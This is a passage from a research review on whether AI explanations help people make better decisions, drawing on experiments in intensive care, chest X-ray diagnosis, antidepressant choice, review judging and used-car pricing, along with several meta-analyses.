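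### Why trust, satisfaction and predicting the AI are poor substitutes

Asking people whether they liked an explanation is easier than testing their decisions. Another common shortcut is to show people a case and its explanation and ask them to predict the AI's answer, on the theory that people who can predict an AI understand it. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether the results of these two methods match the results of real decisions.

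Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and considered whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Some of its explanations showed four similar plates, and others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people were shown the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw recommendations with explanations.

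People who predicted the AI's answers got 64% right with either kind of explanation, but they trusted the AI more when it showed similar plates, and 62% preferred that version. People who made the decisions trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred the lists. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with lists, compared with 63% with similar plates. A developer who relied on trust and preference among the people making decisions would have chosen the explanation that left them worse at catching errors, while one who relied on how well people predicted the AI would have found no difference.

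Buçinca and colleagues suspect that prediction tasks make people study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. When 11 people thought aloud while deciding, most preferred explanations that showed similar plates, as people in the prediction experiment had. Talking about the explanations apparently made them pay more attention.

This was one task with online workers and a simulated AI, though the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Other evidence suggests that trust is easy to manipulate. In an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, cited by Buçinca and colleagues, people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when its explanations were misleading as when they truthfully revealed the bias.

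People's reports of how much they rely on an AI are somewhat related to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on the AI agreed with it more often (correlation 0.43). But self-reported reliance explained only 18% of the variation in agreement, and agreement includes agreeing with wrong recommendations. Participants who reported more reliance also tended to use the AI's explanations more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance. Eye-tracking shows that people can also misjudge how much attention they paid to an explanation.

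### The average effect across experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into an average, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Three meta-analyses are relevant to explanations. The earliest, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), found nine articles with comparable data. Vaccaro and colleagues asked more broadly whether people and AI do better together, and combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The most recent, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), combined 33 studies from 27 articles.

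All three express effects in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared. They divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is not unusual in these experiments, an effect of 0.1 means one more correct decision in every 100. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which show how precise each estimated average is.

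| Meta-analysis | AI help compared with no AI | Explanations compared with a bare recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | no significant difference between results with and without explanations |
| Haag | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

People with an AI's help did better than people without it, and nearly all of that gain came from the recommendation. Assuming a 10-point spread, Haag's estimate for explanations amounts to less than one extra correct decision in 100. Haag's estimate is not independent of Schemmer and colleagues' because Haag's data include articles they had already analysed. Schemmer and colleagues also count a confidence score as an explanation, whereas Haag includes some recommendations with confidence scores in the comparison group of bare recommendations.

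Haag also rated each study for risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials. Often the researchers had not described how they assigned people to groups, or had excluded some participants afterwards. In studies at low risk of bias, the effect of explanations was 0.05, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. It was 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. Weak methods may therefore explain part of the small benefit in the table.

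Even if the average effect is near zero, explanations could help a lot in some settings and do harm in others. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie between −0.59 and 0.74. Their largest gain came from an experiment on choosing insulin doses, but it compared only 15 people with 8. Haag found less variation, and most of it came from five unusual results. The kind of explanation did not account for the variation. The effect was 0.11 for feature importance, 0.07 for similar past cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could be due to chance.

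Vaccaro and colleagues' results are more discouraging for people who hope that a person and an AI will correct each other's mistakes. On average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, a difference of −0.23 (interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks. In classifying birds, people alone got 81% right, the AI alone got 73%, and the two together got 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55%, the AI alone got 73%, and the two together got 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, people's corrections will add less as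 AI systems overtake them at more tasks, unless explanations or some other help can make up for the missing skill.

These averages are limited because they combine accuracy results, and as the invented experiment shows, accuracy can rise simply because people agree more with an AI that is usually right. Haag's analysis also covers only feature importance, similar cases and counterfactuals, so it has little bearing on the written rationales that language models now produce.

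A newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), addresses both gaps. It tested written explanations with an AI that gave either one overall recommendation or separate advice for each kind of input. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with the overall recommendation and by 3.8 points with separate advice. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong advice by similar amounts, and the researchers caution against treating the gain in appropriate reliance as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

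### Outcome feedback

People might need practice to learn what an explanation looks like when the AI is wrong. Practice helps most when they find out after each decision whether it was correct, which researchers call outcome feedback. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (December 2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had analysed and found that participants received this feedback in only 10 of them. Participants typically completed about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice beforehand.

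Berger and colleagues then compared the results with and without feedback, using the strict test of whether a person with an AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. The ranges below are 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

| Results included | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
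| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Only those with explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

People who saw explanations without feedback clearly did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. People who had both explanations and feedback tended to do better than that baseline, though the interval includes zero. The estimated difference between these two groups was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback made a difference when there were no explanations.

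The pattern makes sense if people can learn from explanations. Someone who keeps finding out that the AI was wrong when it cited a mole's colour can start to distrust that reason. Without that feedback, people can only judge an explanation by how plausible it seems.

However, the favourable estimate comes from 24 results, against 148 for explanations without feedback, and only four of the ten feedback papers tested explanations. No study in the set gave feedback to some participants but not others. The papers that gave feedback also used different tasks, AI systems and participants from those that didn't, and any of these could have produced the difference. The direction of the results held when Berger and colleagues added the other study characteristics to their model one at a time, but an unrecorded characteristic could still explain the difference.

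The journal version, published in September 2026, has a more cautious title, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. It adds that the results are correlational and that only experiments varying the feedback can show what causes the improvement.

Those experiments would also have to use the kind of feedback that people get at work. Berger and colleagues note that learning is harder when feedback is late or unreliable, and in many jobs it is also incomplete. A dermatologist gets a laboratory result for a removed mole, but may never hear about one that the AI called harmless and nobody removed. A loan officer who follows the AI's advice to refuse a loan will not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

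## When people do not look at or use the explanation

People can't learn from an explanation unless they read it. Researchers at Imperial College London tested whether intensive-care doctors do so when treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Doctors treat sepsis with fluid through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Badly wrong doses of either can kill, but nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient, and doctors often prescribe very different amounts for the same patient.

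### An explanation that did not change the dose

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 doctors to prescribe both treatments for 16 patients each, using records on a computer screen. For some patients the doctors saw only the record. For others they also saw the doses doctors had given to similar patients, an AI's recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient with different kinds of help, so the researchers could measure how much each kind changed the dose.

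The recommendations came from the AI Clinician, a system published in 2018 and trained on the records of 17,083 patients. It sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements and recommends the doses that seem to give each group the best chance of survival. The explanation, a form of feature importance, listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average.

A recommendation alone changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and a recommendation with an explanation changed it by 85. Both changed the vasopressor dose by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The doctors spent about 83 seconds on a case with an explanation, 79 seconds with a recommendation alone and 83 with the record alone. A five-item list takes only a few seconds to read, so these times can't show whether the doctors skipped it.

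Afterwards the doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness. Those who gave higher ratings did not prescribe doses any closer to the AI's when they saw an explanation, so asking doctors whether explanations helped would not have shown which doctors the explanations influenced.

Several doctors said that the listed measurements made no medical sense as reasons for the dose. The design of the explanation may be partly to blame, because the list showed why the AI had put the patient in a particular group, but a doctor choosing a dose needs to know why patients in that group should receive it.

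### Where the doctors looked

Two later papers from the same researchers describe a single, more realistic experiment. In it, 38 doctors entered a simulated ward one at a time, with a patient mannequin, a paper chart, a monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. They examined the patient, prescribed both treatments, saw an AI's advice on a large television screen and prescribed again. They then said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its recommended doses automatically.

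The researchers had made up the AI and all its advice. Each doctor saw six patients, four with safe advice and two with unsafe advice, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. The screen also showed four explanations: how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives, how the dose would change the risk of death, which five measurements mattered most, and which three past cases had most influenced the AI.

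Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, for the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked. The doctors made 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the difference came from fixations on the recommendation itself. They made 94 fixations on the explanations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. That difference could be due to chance, and the researchers calculated that they had too few doctors to detect a real one.

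The doctors looked at the explanations three to six times as much as chance would predict, given the space the explanations took up. But there was no clear sign that they turned to the explanations for help when the advice was dangerous, as they would have to for the explanations to protect against it.

The doctors' opinions did not match where they looked either. The three past cases drew the most attention relative to their size, yet the doctors rated them 1.4 out of 4 for usefulness, compared with 3.2 for the explanations in general. Text takes longer to read than a chart, so a long look may only mean that an explanation was hard to read. Clicks are also ambiguous, because curious and confused users can both click a lot. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) studied a tool for assessing whether algorithms are fair and found that the number of times people hovered over or clicked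 on explanations was unrelated to how well they understood the tool.

### Errors the doctors caught from their own knowledge

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 doctors, who would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure also counts doctors who let the advice stand and asked for a second opinion. The rates of 83% and 29% correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5, compared with 0.68 in the invented experiment on moles.

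The explanations are unlikely to have produced this result, because the researchers showed the same four explanations for each patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe. They did this to keep the experiment small, which made the first premise false by design. A doctor who studied the explanations closely would have found no sign in them that the advice was unsafe, except perhaps a poor fit with the recommended dose.

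The doctors also didn't look at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin any more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues see no outward sign that the doctors wanted to find out what had gone wrong with the AI. A simpler account is that they didn't need to, because they evidently caught the errors from their own knowledge. They had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, and an intensive-care doctor can recognise a wildly different one at a glance.

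Other results fit that account. The nurse made three scripted attempts to persuade each doctor to accept one piece of unsafe advice, and failed 95% of the time. The two doctors who accepted it were both junior. Doctors with less than five years in intensive care also asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior doctors.

The 83% probably overstates how many errors doctors would catch on a real ward. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, and subtler mistakes would be harder to spot. The doctors were under no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients, which may have made them wary. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show how explanations affected the decisions.

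Doctors could also reject unsafe advice and still be influenced by it. The average vasopressor dose changed by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were further from the doctors' first choices, and the weight of advice, meaning the fraction of that distance the doctors moved, was similar in both cases. The doctors whose doses changed most tended to be those who asked for a second opinion.

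### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

Doctors who read an AI's advice can use some of it and discard the rest. For *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records and asked 24 clinicians in an American hospital system to think aloud while treating four patients. The researchers chose patients for whom the AI disagreed with what most doctors had done. Each clinician treated the first patient without AI, the second with only a recommendation, the third with feature importance added, and the fourth with a chart comparing five possible treatments.

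Clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time, whether or not its recommendation came with an explanation, and 33% of the time when they saw no recommendation. But they rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when its recommendation came with feature importance than when it came alone. The explanations always appeared later in the session, so familiarity with the AI could have raised the ratings. With only 24 decisions for each version, the study could also have missed a modest change in behaviour.

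*Show me the evidence* (2026), a newer experiment on fact-checking, found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. People rated some written explanations as more useful than no explanation, but they followed correct AI advice 71% to 76% of the time in every condition.

The transcripts show why agreement with the AI changed so little. Seven of the 24 clinicians made every decision themselves. Most of those seven still read the recommendation, and criticised it based on the view they had already formed. Three others adopted or rejected the AI's whole plan depending on how sure they were, and two always accepted at least part of it.

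The remaining twelve negotiated, for example by accepting the fluid but refusing the vasopressor, changing the dose, or keeping the AI's suggestion in reserve for a couple of hours. This group made the most use of the explanations. One clinician abandoned a plan to restart vasopressors after the chart showed that few doctors had done so for similar patients. Another rejected a recommendation because the explanation cited a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys clear, and the clinician could not see why that favoured fluid over vasopressors.

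This last case seems to fit the protective argument, in which a reader finds a poor reason and rejects the advice. But no one knows which dose was right, so the advice may have been good. The explanation could not show which dose was right either, because, like the list in the 2023 study, it covered only how the AI had grouped the patient.

The negotiators, who used some of the advice, rated the AI 4.6 out of 7 for usefulness on average, while everyone else rated it 2.8. But these ratings did not show whether the explanations had changed any particular decision.

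### How much people read when nothing seems wrong

People without expertise in a task may have more reason to read an AI's explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants studied a student's grades and background, made a prediction, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Three groups also saw an explanation of feature importance, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text, and a fourth group saw no explanation. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

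In one study, researchers hid an instruction inside the explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who were shown it, 87% did not follow the instruction. They had all passed an ordinary attention test, and their predictions were about as accurate as those of people who did the task in a laboratory.

The researchers admit that they hid the instruction too well. They also put it in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so the 87% mainly shows how few people read closely when they have no reason to doubt the AI. Across all the cases, people spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. In 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds.

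When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched more often when the AI was right (48%) than when it was wrong (34%), which shows some ability to tell good advice from bad. The longer explanations held people's attention. Those who saw a text explanation took about four times as long over their final answer as those who saw no explanation, but this did not make everyone more discerning. Among people who saw the text, those with no experience of AI switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, while those with experience switched 51% and 37% of the time. These subgroups are small, and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

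### When it is reasonable not to read

Reading an explanation takes time, and the information in it may not be worth the effort. One clinician in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues described having to guess where a recommendation had come from, and said "you spend a little bit more mental energy thinking about that". Clinicians also rated cases as harder when they saw the chart of possible treatments than when they had no AI.

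An explanation can also take attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze of 16 hospital staff while they reviewed an AI's suggested changes to a nursing rota. Some suggestions came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing". When reasons were shown, the median share of gaze on the rota itself fell from 71% to 64%. Staff accepted about the same number of suggestions with reasons (4.50 out of six) as without them (4.44). The researchers suggest that the reasons spared staff some checking, but they did not plant any errors for staff to catch, so it isn't clear whether staff skipped any useful checks. The effect depends on the design. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found that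 cues about where to look on a chest X-ray led readers to return to the image more often when the AI was wrong.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from many explanations. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider an ideal decision-maker who has the facts of a case and the AI's recommendation, and who knows how often each combination of facts goes with each outcome. They prove that:

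best average result with facts, recommendation and explanation = best average result with facts and recommendation

The proof works because the AI's developers compute the explanation from the facts and the recommendation. Someone who already has both could in principle work out the explanation, so they learn nothing new about the patient from it.

No real doctor knows all those frequencies or notices every detail, so an explanation can still help by pointing to a measurement in the patient's record that the doctor overlooked. Guo and colleagues tested this with hospital data, including chest X-rays, and an invented decision about whether to perform a biopsy. LIME, SHAP and similar past cases each carried much less information about the right decision than the patient's data did.

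Doctors may also have better uses for their time than reading an explanation. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the sepsis study said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or a test of how the patient's circulation responds to having their legs raised. The AI did not have these results. A doctor who doubts its advice could reasonably run one of those tests instead of studying the explanation.

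Whether reading explanations is worthwhile therefore depends on how many errors the person would miss without them. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and a doctor rejects 17 of those on sight, close to the rate in the simulated ward. At 15 seconds each, reading every explanation would take 25 minutes and could expose at most three more errors. That could be worthwhile in intensive care, provided the explanations for wrong recommendations differ from those for correct ones. Someone who would reject only two of the 20 on sight could catch up to 18 more in the same 25 minutes, but may be less able to understand the explanations.

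Reading the explanation only when the AI's answer is surprising, which is roughly what the online participants did, saves time but misses every error that the person and the AI share. When the AI agreed with these participants' first answer, they changed it in only 0.68% of cases, whether or not it was right.

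## When an explanation persuades people of wrong answers

People who read an explanation may become more convinced of the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. If so, the fourth premise fails, because it requires people to judge right and wrong recommendations differently. One large trial tested this premise under favorable conditions by giving clinicians explanations that clearly showed the AI's mistake.

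### Heatmaps of an AI looking in the wrong place

Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can all cause respiratory failure, in which patients can't get enough oxygen into their blood. In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge how likely each cause was. Each clinician saw nine cases, with the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. In some cases they also saw an AI's rating of how likely each disease was. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw heatmaps with these ratings and 231 saw the ratings alone.

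Some of the AI models were reasonably accurate. The researchers had deliberately biased the others, for example by training a model to give patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that this model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy |
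|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | about 73% |
| Standard AI | +2.9 | about 76% |
| Standard AI with heatmaps | +4.4 | about 77% |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | about 62% |
| Biased AI with heatmaps | −9.0 | about 64% |

Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased AI, and Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports that the recovery was not statistically significant. The heatmaps did not make the biased AI more persuasive, but they failed as a warning, even though anyone who understood them had good grounds to reject the recommendation.

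To understand the explanations, a clinician had to know that the colours marked what had influenced the AI, notice that they lay on bone, realise that bone reveals age, and conclude that the AI was guessing from the patient's age. Nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so most had no reason to suspect this kind of error.

The wrong answers were probably also hard to spot without the heatmaps. Pneumonia is a believable diagnosis for an 80-year-old who is struggling to breathe. In the simulated sepsis ward, the unsafe doses were extreme enough for most doctors to reject immediately. The clinicians diagnosed only 73% of cases correctly on their own, so they would often have had no firm opinion to weigh against the AI's.

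Even when an AI is accurate, heatmaps may add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of explanations for medical images, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They got 82.5% right on their own, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The difference between the last two could be due to chance.

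Jabbour and colleagues suggested that clinicians might need training with heatmaps, or that text might describe an AI's reasoning better than pictures do.

### Text beside chest X-rays

People do like written explanations more, but these can make an AI's errors harder to catch. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays. All had training in reading X-rays, but they did not have to be radiologists. For each image, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Every participant read 20 images with no explanation, 20 with heatmaps, 20 with a written rationale and 20 with both. The rationales came from a model that the researchers had trained on radiology reports. This kind of model is older and more specialised than today's general language models.

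When the AI was wrong, participants with text alone were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those with text and heatmaps together, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with heatmaps alone. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave a written rationale and an average of 63.8% of the time when it didn't. Over all 80 images, accuracy was similar across the four versions, because the extra agreement helped when the AI was right.

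Participants nevertheless ranked the text version first on average and heatmaps last. They thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same classifier produced both sets of recommendations.

Adding heatmaps to text explanations reduced the over-reliance that text alone produced, but did not reliably prevent it. Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, separately from whether the AI's recommendation was right. A rationale might accurately describe a shadow on the lung and then attribute it to the wrong disease. When the AI was wrong but its rationale contained mostly correct information, participants were about 10 points more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation.

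Showing text and heatmaps together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation when right answers came with good explanations and wrong answers with poor ones. When the pairing was reversed, accuracy was 3.9 points lower than with no explanation, though that difference could be due to chance. The benefit therefore depended on the first premise, that something in the explanation differs between right and wrong recommendations.

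Explanations can also speed up agreement. In a 2022 experiment, 220 American doctors, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was wrong on two of them. Some saw a box around the suspicious part of the image, a local explanation because it concerns the individual case. Others saw a typical example of the diagnosis from the AI's training images, which the researchers treated as a global explanation of how the AI works in general.

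When the advice was right, the doctors made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical examples. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with examples, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with so few cases of wrong advice. The doctors accepted advice faster when they saw boxes, whether it was right or wrong. Since everyone saw some explanation, the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

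### Choosing an antidepressant

A box on an X-ray shows a doctor where to look again, but many treatment decisions offer nothing comparable to inspect. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had scored 24 drugs for each patient, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst.

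Each clinician made five choices alone and twelve with a simulated AI, which recommended a top-scoring drug eight times and a poor one four times. Some recommendations came without an explanation. Others came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the AI, with prescribing rules of thumb (such as preferring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia), or with a placebo saying only that the recommendations were based on the patients' diagnostic codes.

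| Explanation | Average score, right recommendation | Average score, wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians working alone averaged 0.357. The only explanation that made them reliably worse than that was the list of facts shown with a wrong recommendation, which brought the average down to 0.262. They averaged 0.298 when the wrong recommendation came with no explanation, and the difference between those two averages was not significant. The experiment is therefore firmer evidence that wrong recommendations do harm than that the list of facts added to it. None of the explanations reliably undid the harm.

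The clinicians also gained little from correct recommendations. The AI's top choices averaged 0.667, nearly twice the clinicians' own score, but the clinicians averaged 0.356 with its help. Their confidence in their choices was about the same whether the AI was correct, wrong or absent.

### Book reviews and apartment prices

In many experiments the AI is much more accurate than the participants, so agreeing with it more often nearly always improves their accuracy. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used questions on which the AI and unaided people did about equally well. In its experiments, 1,626 online workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right.

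The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or short written arguments for the law answers. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, which was better than either people or the AI alone. People who also saw highlights scored 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

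For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These opposite effects weren't visible in the averages. But for book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes in book reviews by themselves, and may have learned from these obvious errors to rely on it less.

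Better explanations did not solve the problem. When one of the researchers hand-picked convincing phrases from the reviews, people were not significantly more or less accurate than with the AI's own highlights. For the law questions, a researcher wrote a supporting argument for every wrong option, matching the tone and length of the arguments for the right ones. Readers therefore could not identify a wrong answer by its style and had to find the flaw in its logic.

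Participants in the review tasks learned after every answer whether it was correct. Such feedback looked promising in the analysis by Berger and colleagues, but it was evidently not enough here to make explanations useful.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Each law question had four options, so people who doubted the AI's answer still had to find the right one.

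A more transparent model can also distract people from the case they are judging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people estimated apartment prices with help from models that used either two or eight features. The two-feature model valued one apartment at $1.19 million, which was $541,000 too high. People who could see how a model reached its prediction were sometimes less likely to notice such large errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* attributes this to people concentrating on the model's reasoning instead of the apartment.

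### When the explanation raises suspicion

Explanations can also lead people to reject right answers. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to decide from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a teacher. They trained one model to rely on gendered words and another to rely on words relevant to the job. Both models gave the same recommendations, and their errors followed stereotypes, such as mistaking female professors for teachers. Some participants saw highlights from one of the models, and others saw no explanation.

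People overrode an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points more often when gendered words were highlighted than when job-related words were, according to Gallaga's University of Texas article *When Should Humans Override AI?* They also considered the AI less fair. Their overrides tended to go against stereotypes, for example by changing a woman from "teacher" to "professor", but they made them whether the recommendation was right or wrong. Their decisions were no more accurate than those of people who saw job-related highlights or no explanation.

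The highlights still changed how errors were distributed between men and women. Highlighting gendered words narrowed the gap between men's and women's error rates, because people's overrides countered the AI's bias. Highlighting job-related words widened it, because stereotyped recommendations then seemed legitimate and people accepted more of them. An inspector who judged the system by its explanations would have preferred the job-related highlights, which led to less equal results, although the recommendations were identical.

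### Good ideas rejected for good-sounding reasons

The explanations in most of these experiments came from older systems. Language models can now write a page of fluent reasons for any recommendation, and evaluators with many proposals to review may welcome them. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested how such explanations affect decisions. Their 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 early-stage innovations, which were real entries to a competition for social projects run through MIT Solve. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendations, and some saw the same recommendations with written rationales.

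Evaluators followed the AI more often when it gave reasons, but their decisions were no better than those of evaluators who saw only its recommendations. They agreed with it most when its rationale was persuasive and consistent across the criteria. Lane and colleagues also found signs that the rationales led evaluators to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential.

A newer version of the paper strengthens that finding. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that evaluators were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject an idea when these came with reasons, and that they turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel wanted to advance. In the 2025 version, both kinds of AI help beat human evaluators working alone, but in the newer analysis only recommendations without reasons improved decisions.

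The expert panel's opinion is only a stand-in for whether an idea would have succeeded. But mistaken rejections are particularly bad for an organisation because, as with refused loans, it will rarely discover the mistake.

### Used cars and a newer language model

The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested rationales from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 240 people from Germany and Austria who had experience of buying or valuing used cars. Each participant looked at photographs and specifications for 16 cars and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts set the correct answers, and the researchers selected cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time.

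People overrode wrong recommendations about as often with rationales (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). They followed right ones 74.6% of the time with rationales, compared with 69.9% without. These rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.35 with rationales and about 0.27 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Both values are low, so people were poor at telling right recommendations from wrong ones with or without a rationale.

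Some participants also saw two separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. When the assessments agreed, showing them did clearly make people miss more errors. It raised agreement with right recommendations from 70.8% to 80.0%, and reduced overrides of wrong ones from 37.5% to 25.0%. But by design, the AI was right exactly 75% of the time whether or not its assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they could share mistakes. When the assessments conflicted, showing them made almost no difference.

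### Why agreement rises

An explanation might increase agreement by making the AI seem competent or by sparing people the effort of checking. People might also agree because it is reasonable to follow an AI that is usually correct. Each of these causes would call for a different design remedy.

The results for written rationales best fit the idea that explanations persuade people by making the AI seem competent. Kayser's participants thought the same AI was more accurate when its explanations were written than when they were heatmaps, and Lane's evaluators were swayed by persuasive writing. If fluency is responsible, even an empty explanation might persuade people. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which people trusted explanations with no information about the AI about as much as real ones. The placebo in the antidepressant experiment had no clear effect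 on decisions, but it was one flat sentence about diagnostic codes, which is a weak test of fluency.

It is harder to establish that people accept wrong answers because explanations save them the effort of checking. The newer version of the innovation paper blames rationales for "substituting persuasive text for independent verification", and the nursing staff similarly looked less at the rota when the AI gave reasons. However, Kayser's participants took longer with text, at 42.8 seconds per X-ray compared with 36.0 with no explanation. The times don't show whether they spent the extra seconds on the text or the X-ray. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) takes a hopeful view of the effort account, concluding that people will check more if an explanation makes checking easier.

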